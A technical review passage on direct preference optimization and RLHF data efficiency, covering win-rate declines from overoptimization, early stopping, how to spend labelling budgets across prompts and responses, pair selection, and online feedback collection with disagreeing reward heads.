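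GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset, on 256 posts that the policies had not trained on. A win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the evidence is the pattern across many runs, not any single run.

### A peak in the first quarter of the data

For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Most runs with a wide KL budget did best within the first 25% of the pass, or about 23,000 comparisons. Training on the remaining 69,000 made the policy worse, while its KL divergence kept rising. No comparison appeared twice during the pass, so repeated data cannot explain the decline.

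The timing of the peak is approximate, because the team saved only four intermediate checkpoints per run. It also depends on the training settings. These policies peaked about a quarter of the way through the pass, after about 180 updates. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 150, so they had trained at the full rate for about 30 updates. A lower learning rate would presumably have moved the peak later.

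IPO reached a lower KL divergence than DPO and SLiC at the same β, and its win rates fell less. Its fixed target for the margin may explain both results. Win rates for DPO and SLiC also rose and then fell when the team trained a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

However, a smaller β does not always move the policy further from its starting point. Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that β also multiplies the gradient of the loss, so a very small β makes the updates tiny. In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and plain gradient descent, the KL divergence per token rose from 0.54 at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still smaller values the policy stayed close to its starting point. Adaptive optimizers, which the 2024 team and most developers use, partly hide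 this effect. The humps do not depend on this effect, because the team plotted win rates against measured KL divergence.

### How well the RLHF curve fits

The team fitted Gao and colleagues' curve for PPO, R(d) = d(α − β log d), to the win rates. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are again fitted constants. The typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence itself.

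That comparison overstates the evidence for the formula, because a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N sampling, fitted about as well. The results support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but not the logarithm in particular. The constants are also not comparable with those from the PPO runs, because a win rate, unlike a gold reward, can't exceed 100%.

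### Probability can move to responses that nobody compared

Unlike RLHF, DPO does not use a reward model to score new responses, but its loss barely constrains the probability of those responses. The loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, and many different policies can produce the same difference.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is the best, with a quality of 1, B has a quality of 0.5 and C is worthless. The data contain one comparison, in which A beats B. C does not appear. With β = 0.1, two trained policies could look like this:

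| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Gap between log ratios | DPO loss | KL (nats) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Good policy | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.589 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Bad policy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.589 | 1.79 | 0.10 |

Both trained policies make A nine times as probable as B, so they have the same loss. But the bad policy gives the worthless response, C, 90% of the time. It also makes the preferred response, A, less probable than it was before training, yet the loss has fallen. DPO's implicit reward under this policy is 0.22 for C and −0.16 for A, although no labeller compared them. RLHF's explicit KL penalty would have distinguished the two policies, because it averages over the responses the policy gives.

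The loss allows the bad policy but does not favour it. If the policy had a separate parameter for each response, training until A was nine times as probable as B would give probabilities of 0.84 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.06 for C. A neural network uses the same parameters for every response, so an update that separates A from B also changes the probability of C, and the data does not constrain whether it rises or falls.

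Even more policies can minimize the loss when labellers disagree. If B beats A in a second comparison, the loss is lowest whenever the two log ratios are equal, whatever the probability of C. The paper generalizes this case to show that infinitely many policies can minimize the loss while favouring responses absent from the data.

The effect also appeared in a small artificial task. A recurrent neural network that chose a path through a tree, with three options at each step, was trained on three example paths and then on a single comparison. Under all three losses, a large share of the probability moved to a few paths that were in neither the examples nor the comparison. The amount of probability that moved varied considerably between repeated DPO runs, as one would expect if the loss has many solutions.

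A falling probability for the preferred responses is not a warning sign by itself, because the probability fell both while the win rate was improving and while it was declining. The team saw the same hump when it plotted the win rate against the size of this fall.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why the restraint built into DPO weakens during training. If ρ is the gap between the log ratios, the loss near the starting policy is approximately

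$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\rho + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\rho^2$$

The middle term widens the gap and the last term limits it. When the responses come from the current policy, the last term pulls in the same direction as a KL penalty. But an offline dataset contains the starting policy's responses, and the two directions agree less as the policy moves away from its starting point. In a worked example with four responses and a small β, they could be opposite.

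Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the 2024 finding with a newer model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on the same Reddit task with labels from a gold reward model. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. To prevent this decline, they weighted each comparison by how probable its two responses were under the current policy. Win rates then held steady or kept rising through a second pass over the data. The weights shrink as the policy moves away from the data, so the method works at least partly by reducing later updates, much as early stopping would.

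### Larger models declined later and relied less on length

The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had much lower win rates than the two larger ones. At the same β, it moved much further from its starting point and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO its win rate hardly declined.

In offline DPO the policy serves as its own reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other. The Pythia results therefore resemble the finding of Gao and colleagues that larger proxy reward models delay the decline. They seem to conflict with the creative-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, where the largest policy sometimes declined first, but those policies trained on fresh verdicts from a judge of fixed size. The Pythia results provide little evidence about what a larger policy would do under a fixed source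 of feedback.

The team measured how much the policies relied on length by fitting a straight line from the length of each policy's own summaries of new posts to the log ratio between the trained and starting policies. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and it explained more at every size when the KL budget was small. The team hypothesizes that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget learns the easiest feature first.

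Part of the relationship may be mechanical, since the log ratio sums a term for every word and so tends to grow with length, but that does not obviously explain the difference between model sizes. Length is also not the whole problem, because adding a length penalty to the loss of the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

Pythia models are small and dated, and the team had too little computing power to test larger ones. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) gives scores before and after DPO for two newer chat models. The first two tests cover mathematics, and the next three cover reasoning, programming and open-ended chat, respectively.

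| Test | 7 billion: before | After | Gain | 32 billion: before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | +14.5 | 74.4 | 86.6 | +12.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 23.5 | +16.8 | 12.7 | 35.2 | +22.5 |
| BigBench Hard | 51.0 | 69.3 | +18.3 | 69.0 | 82.1 | +13.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | −1.2 | 35.4 | 49.6 | +14.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | +21.5 | 42.2 | 69.7 | +27.5 |
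| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | +0.3 | 87.7 | 87.3 | −0.4 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | +0.4 | 92.1 | 88.9 | −3.2 |

The larger model gained more on AIME, programming and chat. On MATH and BigBench Hard it gained fewer points but removed a larger share of its errors: 48% versus the smaller model's 42% on MATH, and 42% versus 37% on BigBench Hard. Larger models evidently do not always gain less from DPO. The comparison is imprecise because the larger model belongs to a later release, Olmo 3.1, and its training may have differed in other ways. The preference labels also came from models rather than people.

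### The loss does not show when to stop

If win rates peak early, a developer needs a way to find the peak. Loss on held-out data is a poor guide for DPO, although the usual practice in machine learning is to stop training when it starts to rise. In the Pythia runs, the win rate had little relation to the loss or to how accurately the policy's implied rewards ranked pairs. Under IPO, more accurate models had slightly higher win rates, but only because the larger models did better on both measures.

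*Preference learning made easy* (2025) suggests a theoretical reason why stopping after one pass can help even when nothing in the loss points to overfitting. The DPO loss can fall without the win rate improving or the policy moving closer to the starting policy, as happens with the bad policy in the three-response example.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found the mismatch between held-out loss and win rate in models with current architectures. They trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the SFT model after every pass through the data. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the best win rate, and higher losses often went with better win rates. Stopping at the lowest loss can therefore end training too early and miss further gains.

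Contrary to their argument, their own timings suggest that developers can follow the win rate during training. Generating and judging 805 responses from an 8-billion-parameter model took about half an hour, while one pass of ordinary training took 3.6 hours. A more serious difficulty is that the judge may share the policy's biases, such as a preference for longer responses.

Barla and colleagues make the policy itself more conservative. They split the comparisons into separate parts and train a small add-on to the same model on each part. They then generate text using the lowest probability that any add-on gives to each word, so a response that only one part of the data favours stays improbable. The method improved on DPO for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and still worked well at 34 billion. It resembles the groups of reward models that Coste and colleagues used in RLHF, but each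 add-on learns from only a fraction of the comparisons.

### Repeated passes and fresh pairs

The Pythia runs made a single pass over the data, so they show the combined effect of more fresh pairs and more updates, but not the effect of repetition. Two later experiments repeated the data, and in both, the extra passes helped for a while.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict people's preferences between responses that contain advertising. When the advertising carried no label, accuracy on new questions changed as follows:

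| Passes over the data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 36.5 | 46.6 | 54.4 | 55.8 | 55.4 | 55.8 |

The second pass through the training data added almost eight points, and later passes added hardly anything. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used DPO to improve forecasts of real events. Accuracy levelled off at the fifth pass for one 14-billion-parameter model and at the fourth for another.

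Neither experiment measured the quality of open-ended writing, which may be why the extra passes did no visible harm. In the advertising task the answer is one of the two responses or a tie, so probability can shift to few other outputs, whereas a Reddit post has countless possible summaries that don't appear in the comparisons.

Training length varies between developers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a Japanese language model for two passes over the data with a large β of 0.5. Ai2 made one pass for its Olmo 3 reasoning models. It also tried different dataset sizes and kept the one with the best test results, because it had found that stopping early was important.

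Training on fewer pairs in a single pass is a way of stopping early. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared training on 100,000, 150,000, 200,000 and all 264,806 of its preference pairs, and a subset was typically slightly better than the full set. It chose among these sizes by test results, which favours subsets that scored well by chance, but a large benefit from the last 65,000 pairs would still have been visible.

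Extra preference pairs can also keep changing a model after the intended benefit has levelled off. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) used DPO to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to resist misleading arguments, training on between 20% and 100% of the available pairs. When all the pairs rewarded resistance, the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers soon stopped falling, but the model kept becoming less likely to accept valid corrections. A dataset that also rewarded accepting good corrections produced slower, more even progress and reduced that likelihood less. The useful amount of training therefore depended on what the additional pairs contained, which experiments with new prompts test more directly.

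## More prompts or more responses per prompt in direct preference optimization

A developer can enlarge a DPO dataset by adding prompts, sampling more responses to existing prompts, or forming more pairs from responses already judged. Hou and colleagues found that new questions helped a reward model more than extra solutions to old ones did. Studies of DPO appear to disagree, largely because different teams mean different things by "more responses".

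### New prompts and new pairs in Tülu 3

Ai2's *Tulu 3* (2024) reports many tests from the development of two chat models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool each wrote a response. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Each prompt gave one comparison, in which the response with the highest average rating was preferred and a random lower-rated response was rejected.

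When the team increased the number of unique prompts, scores rose noticeably on several benchmarks. Its final datasets contained 271,409 comparisons for the smaller model and 334,302 for the larger one.

Ai2 found that training on more pairs from the same prompts did not help. It used UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, giving six possible pairs per prompt. Ai2 trained models on 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs, the last being nearly every possible pair. The model trained on the most pairs did about as well on average as the one trained on the fewest. Scores fell slightly on reading comprehension, school arithmetic and AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests.

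The extra pairs only recombined existing ratings, so they added no new judgements. Their preferred responses were also worse. If the four responses have a clear order, the best one wins three of the six pairs, the second-best wins two and the third-best wins one, so half the pairs train the policy to favour a response that is not the best of the four. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred response and less on that of the rejected one.

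The larger sets probably also meant more updates, which can hurt performance on their own. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, Ai2 used a version of DPO that divides each log probability by the length of the response. One pass over the data raised the average benchmark score from 55.7 to 57.3, but three passes at the same learning rate lowered it to 53.4. The extra updates could therefore have cancelled out any benefit from the new pairs.

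A tiny experiment on writing sonnets gave a similar result. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports no gain over the SFT model from 325 pairs on 65 prompts, but a very slight gain from 65 pairs on 65 prompts the model had not seen.

### Which prompts and whose responses

Some new prompts are more useful than others. Ai2 compared 100,000 prompts that the model had already seen in supervised fine-tuning with unused prompts from the same sources, and the unused prompts gave slightly better results. But with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the prompts already seen gave better results alone than combined with unused ones. Ai2 left 82,783 unused WildChat prompts out of the 8-billion-parameter model's dataset but included them in the 70-billion-parameter model's. New mathematics and programming prompts,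 written from the viewpoint of invented people, improved neither skill and slightly lowered the average score.

These choices had small effects. Average scores for the 14 published mixtures, which Ai2 tested mostly on the smaller model, range only from 60.5 to 62.3.

The responses also matter when the prompts stay the same. Adding pairs with one response from the SFT model gave better results than using pairs with only other models' responses. Ai2 also kept the prompts from three public preference datasets but replaced the responses and labels with its own, and the new versions did better than the originals.

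The complete mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and by 3.3 at 70 billion. Ai2 suspects that most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than Ai2's own 70-billion-parameter model. A large policy may therefore need better responses before more data can help it. The two datasets differ in prompts, responses and size, so the comparison does not show that larger policies gain more from new prompts.

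### Why another team found the opposite

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, concluded that adding responses per prompt helps more than adding prompts. They started from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, which has two responses per prompt, and added up to two more from the older models Curie and Alpaca. They scored and ranked all the responses with a reward model, then compared datasets with the same total number of ranked responses.

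The next table gives the average score from a second reward model for datasets of 48,000 responses. The "ranking" method, preference ranking optimization, trains the policy to favour each response over all those ranked below it.

| Policy and method | 24,000 prompts × 2 | 16,000 prompts × 3 | 12,000 prompts × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion, ranking | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion, supervised | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
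| LLaMA, 7 billion, ranking | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion, supervised | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |

Four responses per prompt beat two in every row, and also in the same comparison with 6,000 responses. Adding prompts also helped, but less. With the ranking method, the OPT policy scored 52.8 with 12,000 prompts and two responses per prompt. Doubling the number of prompts raised the score by 1.0 point, while doubling the responses per prompt raised it by 2.5 points.

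The difference in design explains most of the conflict with Ai2's results. Neither of Song and colleagues' methods is DPO, and the supervised one trains the policy only to imitate the top-ranked response, without comparing it to the others. Moving from two responses per prompt to four, at a fixed total, still raised the supervised method's score by an average of 1.7 points across both policies and both budgets, compared with 2.0 for the ranking method. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having a better response to imitate.

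If Ai2 built the 64,000-pair set the way it built its own data, the preferred response was already the best of four, so the extra pairs added no new or better responses and could not provide this benefit. Song and colleagues moved from the best of two responses to the best of four, so the two experiments do not contradict each other.

The team measured its budget in ranked responses rather than comparisons, which also favoured using more responses per prompt. Its 48,000 responses form 24,000 pairs with two responses per prompt and 72,000 with four. The extra pairs cannot be the main reason for the result, because the supervised method improved without using them.

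Song and colleagues' choice of metric probably made new prompts look less valuable than they are. Their test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the experiment did not measure whether variety helps with unfamiliar tasks. Ai2's average covers knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following, where a wider range of prompts is more likely to matter. Song and colleagues' two reward models also came from the same developer, so the one used to score the policies may have rated responses similarly to the one used to rank the data.

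The same team proposed a measure of prompt diversity,

$$d = r_{\text{unique}}\; m^{p}$$

where m is the number of prompts and r_unique is the number of different two-token sequences divided by the number of all such sequences in the text. They set p to 0.5. The policy's reward followed a straight line in d much more closely than a straight line in m.

This is weak evidence that varied wording matters. Gains slow as prompts accumulate, so a straight line in m was bound to fit poorly, and the square root of m might have fitted well without r_unique. A more direct test added 6,000 prompts to an existing 6,000, chosen either at random or for their low overlap with the others. The low-overlap prompts raised d from 18.86 to 19.75 and the reward by an average of 0.25 points over six settings, though the reward fell in one.

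### The improvement curve from 20% to 100% of the data

In *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, Bernardelle and Demartini (2024) measured how DPO improves as a mixed dataset grows. They combined three public collections into a training set of 67,248 comparisons and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of it, with three random samples at each size. They calculated improvement on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, by subtracting the starting model's share of wins from the trained model's.

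The improvement generally rose with more data, but it dipped at 60% of the dataset, then recovered and flattened towards the full dataset. It peaked at 19.1 points and averaged 15.4, about four fifths of the peak, which implies that the curve was fairly flat over much of its range. The share of ties fell as the data grew but rose again at 100%, which the team took as another sign of a plateau.

The dip may be noise. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and one of the three runs followed a different path from the other two between 40% and 80%.

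Bernardelle and Demartini also trained on each collection separately:

| Training data | Comparisons | Peak improvement (points) | Average improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 6,048 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Questions and answers, smaller set | 10,320 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Questions and answers, larger set | 50,880 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| All three | 67,248 | 19.1 | 15.4 |

The combined set has only a third more comparisons than the largest single collection but produced twice the average improvement. Size alone is unlikely to explain this, so mixing different kinds of prompts and responses probably helped. The conversation set also reached almost the same peak as a set eight times larger. Both conclusions are tentative because the test is noisy.

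Later open models have not needed ever larger datasets. The DPO set that Ai2 released for its Olmo 3 chat models has 259,922 comparisons, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). This is slightly fewer than Ai2 used for the smaller Tülu 3 model a year earlier. *Olmo 3* reports that for the reasoning models, Ai2 took the three most successful prompt mixtures from the chat experiments and generated new responses with reasoning models, because testing every mixture again on long responses would have taken too much compute.

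### From 5 to 400 responses per prompt

A developer who uses a reward model to label responses can sample far more of them than people could read. The usual method pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how this method works as the number of samples grows, using UltraFeedback's prompts and four policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

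For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for response length, changed as follows:

| Responses per prompt | Win rate with best against worst (%) |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 23.8 |
| 2 | 31.9 |
| 5 | 45.2 |
| 20 | 46.9 |
| 60 | 43.0 |
| 400 | 42.0 |

Going from two responses per prompt to five added 13 points, but it added much less for some other policies, including less than one point for the Mistral model without earlier chat training. Sampling more than 20 responses per prompt made the Llama policy worse.

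The problem was the rejected response. Xiao and colleagues described each response by its distance from the average score μ for that prompt, in standard deviations σ. With 400 samples per prompt, they kept the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and varied the rejected one:

| Rejected response | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 |
| μ | 48.2 |
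| μ + σ | 42.3 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 |

Xiao and colleagues' results suggest a wide range of good choices for the rejected response, although the researchers call μ − 2σ crucial. AlpacaEval has only 805 questions, so a one-point difference between μ − 2σ and μ could easily be due to chance. The policy did badly only when the rejected response was the very worst, or nearly as good as the preferred one.

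To explain why the lowest-scoring response stops being useful, the team points out that the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n normally distributed scores is about

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$$

The DPO loss depends on the policy's own implied rewards, not the reward model's scores. The implied rewards start out equal for both responses in every pair, so a large gap in reward model score can weaken the learning signal only indirectly, by making the pair easy for the policy to separate. As the policy separates the two responses, the gap between their implied rewards widens, the logarithm of the sigmoid in the loss approaches zero, and the pair gives a weaker learning signal.

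The training losses fit this indirect version, since training on pairs of best and worst responses gave the lowest loss but not the best win rate. The worst of 400 responses is probably an unusual failure, such as a broken or irrelevant answer. A policy can quickly learn to avoid such failures, which it rarely produces anyway, without learning what separates its good responses from its ordinary ones.

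Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend using the highest-scoring of all n samples as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring of a random five as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean if scores are normally distributed. This was still low enough, which is consistent with the table. With this method, performance rose as n increased from 5 to 200 for all four policies, except for a slight drop after 100 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

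The gains were small for the amount of sampling. In the same team's tests, going from 5 to 400 responses per prompt, with better pairing, raised the Llama policy's score from 45.2% to 49.1%. Another group had already reported 48.2% for the same model with ordinary DPO and 5 responses per prompt.

### Choosing more similar pairs

Two responses can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality, such as tone or layout. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed choosing pairs with a large gap in quality but few other differences. Their measure is

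$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, Δr is the difference in reward, e is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and p is the difference between their log probabilities under the starting policy. Across various datasets for three small policies, the average value of this measure had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The reward difference alone had a correlation of 0.43.

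For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, choosing pairs this way from five responses hardly changed the length-adjusted win rate, which was 22.41%, compared with 22.36% for ordinary pairing. With eight responses per prompt, it rose to 23.35%. This 0.94-point increase required about 180,000 extra responses to 60,000 prompts and is small enough to be chance.

Huang and Goyal suspect that sampling from a single model limits how varied the responses can be. But the gain could be small even without this limit, because if quality is normally distributed, the best of eight responses is on average only 0.26 standard deviations better than the best of five.

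The policy's own responses are a good default, but responses from other models sometimes helped more. A 1-billion-parameter Llama policy reached 24.6% when both responses in each pair came from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with 22.8% when they were its own. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat did much better with its own responses, at 22.4% compared with 15.9%.

### Comparisons that are too difficult

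Some comparisons make a policy worse even when their labels seem to be right. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of a dataset, calculated their DPO loss on each comparison in the other half, and treated comparisons with a high loss as difficult. The ranking was consistent, since different training runs learned the same comparisons early and the same ones late.

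In tests with four policies of 7 to 9 billion parameters, training on the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, or the easiest 60% of a smaller collection, gave better results than training on the full dataset. Sorting the easy comparisons by difficulty made little difference, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

Wrong labels did not appear to be the main cause, because the decline remained when the team reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of comparisons. But this test would not detect pairs of about equal quality, where the label is close to random and reversing it changes nothing. Some of the difficult comparisons may therefore be uninformative for models of any size.

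Gao, Li and colleagues see difficulty as relative to the policy. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 7,000 comparisons, sorted from easy to hard. They estimated that performance peaked with the easiest 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and the easiest 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

The larger model may tolerate harder comparisons or just longer training. The team sorted the data by difficulty, so the policy always trained on the hard comparisons last. In the Pythia experiments, small DPO policies also declined sooner than large ones, although the comparisons were not sorted by difficulty. Gao, Li and colleagues also used a small β of 0.01, which makes such a decline more likely.

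On AlpacaEval, filtering raised the length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% with ordinary DPO to 27.1% for a Mistral policy, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for a Llama one. The ordinary DPO scores come from another paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. The method also favours longer responses, which is why the unadjusted win rates rose even more.

ByteDance's selection for PPO kept the prompts with the lowest rewards, but this does not contradict the earlier rule because it uses a different kind of difficulty. A policy that gets a low reward for one response may still be able to learn to rank two.

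### Spending a fixed labelling budget

Suppose a developer can pay for ratings of 60,000 responses. The next table assumes that quality is normally distributed and that labellers always recognize the best response.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Average quality of the best response (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30,000 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 15,000 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 1.16 |
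| 8 | 7,500 | 1.42 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 1.87 |
| 200 | 300 | 2.75 |

Going from two responses to four nearly doubles the advantage of the preferred response and still leaves 15,000 prompts. Song and colleagues' results support this trade, at least for policies tested on familiar kinds of prompts. Going to eight responses would leave only 7,500 prompts, and Huang and Goyal's small gain suggests that this is rarely worth it. Four or five responses per prompt is therefore a reasonable limit when every rating costs money. Results from Ai2 and from Bernardelle and Demartini suggest spending any further budget on new prompts, preferably from several sources.

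The table overstates the benefit of sampling many responses to each prompt when people label the data. None of these experiments collected new human labels, which are noisier. People disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, so they will often fail to pick the best of five responses.

When a model rather than a person does the labelling, extra responses require only more computing time. A developer can sample dozens per prompt and use the best as the preferred response, as long as the rejected response is not the worst of them. The developer can also use a cheaper judge and spend the savings on more prompts. On 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, Ai2's model scored an average of 57.3 with labels from GPT-4o and 56.6 with labels from the open Llama 3.1 70B.

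It is riskier to skip the labels altogether and always prefer a strong model's response to a weak model's. Huang and Goyal tried this with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and its unadjusted win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, partly because the policy copied the stronger model's emojis and formatting. When a reward model labelled the same pairs, the win rate rose to 11.5%.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) also reports weak results from fixed pairs of models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy gained an average of 3.2 points when trained on an existing preference dataset with responses from a mixture of models. It gained only 0.2 to 1.3 points when one strong model and one weak model supplied all the responses.

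Filtering out difficult comparisons saves no labels, because the developer needs a label to calculate the loss. Each useful comparison costs 1.56 times the price of a label if a small policy can use only 64% of them, and 1.23 times if it can use 81%. The method also trains six extra models on half the data each, which takes as much computation as three more passes over the full dataset. A developer with few labels may do better to train on all of them and stop early, although Gao, Li and colleagues' results suggest that this would recover only part of the gain from filtering.

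## Collecting feedback during training: Google DeepMind's data-efficiency experiment

A developer can collect preference labels a few at a time during training, on the current policy's responses, and use the earlier labels to choose which comparison to label next. In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues reported that fewer than 20,000 comparisons collected this way improved a policy as much as 200,000 collected in advance. They measured this tenfold saving with simulated raters. They also projected a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons by extending two fitted curves far beyond the data. They present this work partly as an answer to Hou and colleagues' pessimistic finding about how RLHF scales.

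### The set-up

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The team took 200,000 training prompts from an internal Google collection covering subjects including writing, coding, summarization, mathematics and science. The team used another 1,000 prompts to tune the methods and another 1,000 for the final evaluation.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the raters. It scored both responses, used the Bradley-Terry model to convert the difference in scores into a probability, and sampled the choice with that probability, which made the labels noisy. The team wanted a simulator much larger than the policy because people's choices may also be too complex for the policy to represent.

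For the evaluation, the trained policy and the starting policy each answered the 1,000 held-out prompts, always taking the most probable next token. The win rate is the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained policy's answer. To write responses for labelling, the policies sampled each token from the five most probable, so that the responses differed enough to be worth comparing.

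Every prompt was unique and received one label, so the numbers of choices, labelled prompts and updates rise together along each curve. The experiment therefore cannot separate their effects.

### Four ways to collect 200,000 choices

All four methods took the labelled prompts in batches of 64, so 200,000 choices make 3,125 batches. The reward model always started from the same network as the policy and had about the same number of parameters.

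| Method | Policy that writes the labelled responses | Training | Pair sent for labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Reward model on all the choices, then the policy | Two random responses |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | Both retrained from their starting points on all the choices so far | Two random responses |
| Online | Current policy | Both adjusted after every batch | Two random responses out of 16 |
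| Information-directed | Current policy | As in online, with 100 extra reward heads | The pair out of 16 on which the heads disagree most |

Periodic RLHF trains a new policy after every 25,600 choices, similar to Anthropic's weekly retraining in 2022. Shorter periods give better results, but each period requires training a new reward model and policy. The online method avoids this retraining because it keeps adjusting the same two models.

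The team also tried updating the policy directly from new preference choices, without a reward model. The best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than the online method.

### A small push that prevents collapse

The policy learns from pairs of its own responses. For a response Y compared with Y′, the update changes the log probability of Y in proportion to

$$p(Y \succ Y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

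where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that Y wins, and ε is a small positive constant that the team calls an affirmative nudge. Each pair enters the update in both orders. If p is 0.8 and ε is zero, the likely winner gets a signal of +0.3 and the likely loser −0.3. With an ε of 0.05 (an illustrative value, since the team does not give its own), the signals are +0.35 and −0.25. A KL penalty also holds the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions, which itself drifts away from the SFT model as training proceeds.

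Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while during online training and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse, but win rates were lower than with the nudge.

Asghari and colleagues do not explain why such a small change works. One possible reason is how the policy samples tokens. If it sampled from its full distribution, the gradient of the log probability would average zero, so adding a constant nudge to every signal would have no effect on average. But when each token is sampled from the five most probable, the average gradient is that of log S, where S is the total probability of those five. The nudge then steadily moves probability from less likely tokens to these five. This would counteract the kind of drift seen in DPO, where probability can move to responses that nobody compared.

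### Labelling where the reward heads disagree

The information-directed method requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. To get one, the team added 100 small networks, or heads, to the reward model's main body. Each head gives its own score and is the sum of two parts, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the choices. The random parts make the heads' scores differ at first, and training brings the scores closer together on the kinds of response that the labels cover. The heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

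Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. The method chooses the pair with the largest variance in predicted preference,

$$\max_{Y,Y'}\; \mathrm{Var}_z\big[p_z(Y \succ Y' \mid x)\big]$$

where z runs over the heads. Variance distinguishes two situations that a single reward model would confuse. Suppose every head gives the first response a 50% chance of winning. The average is 0.5 and the variance is zero, so the pair looks like a toss-up, and a label on it would be little more than a coin flip. Now suppose half the heads say 10% and the other half 90%. The average is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would help to show which half is right.

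In one of the team's examples, the prompt asks whether a remark about the water content of vegetables is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

Coste and colleagues had used disagreement between reward models to lower the reward of suspicious responses. Google DeepMind's experiment uses such disagreement to select what to label, while a separate head, trained on the same preference choices, supplies the reward.

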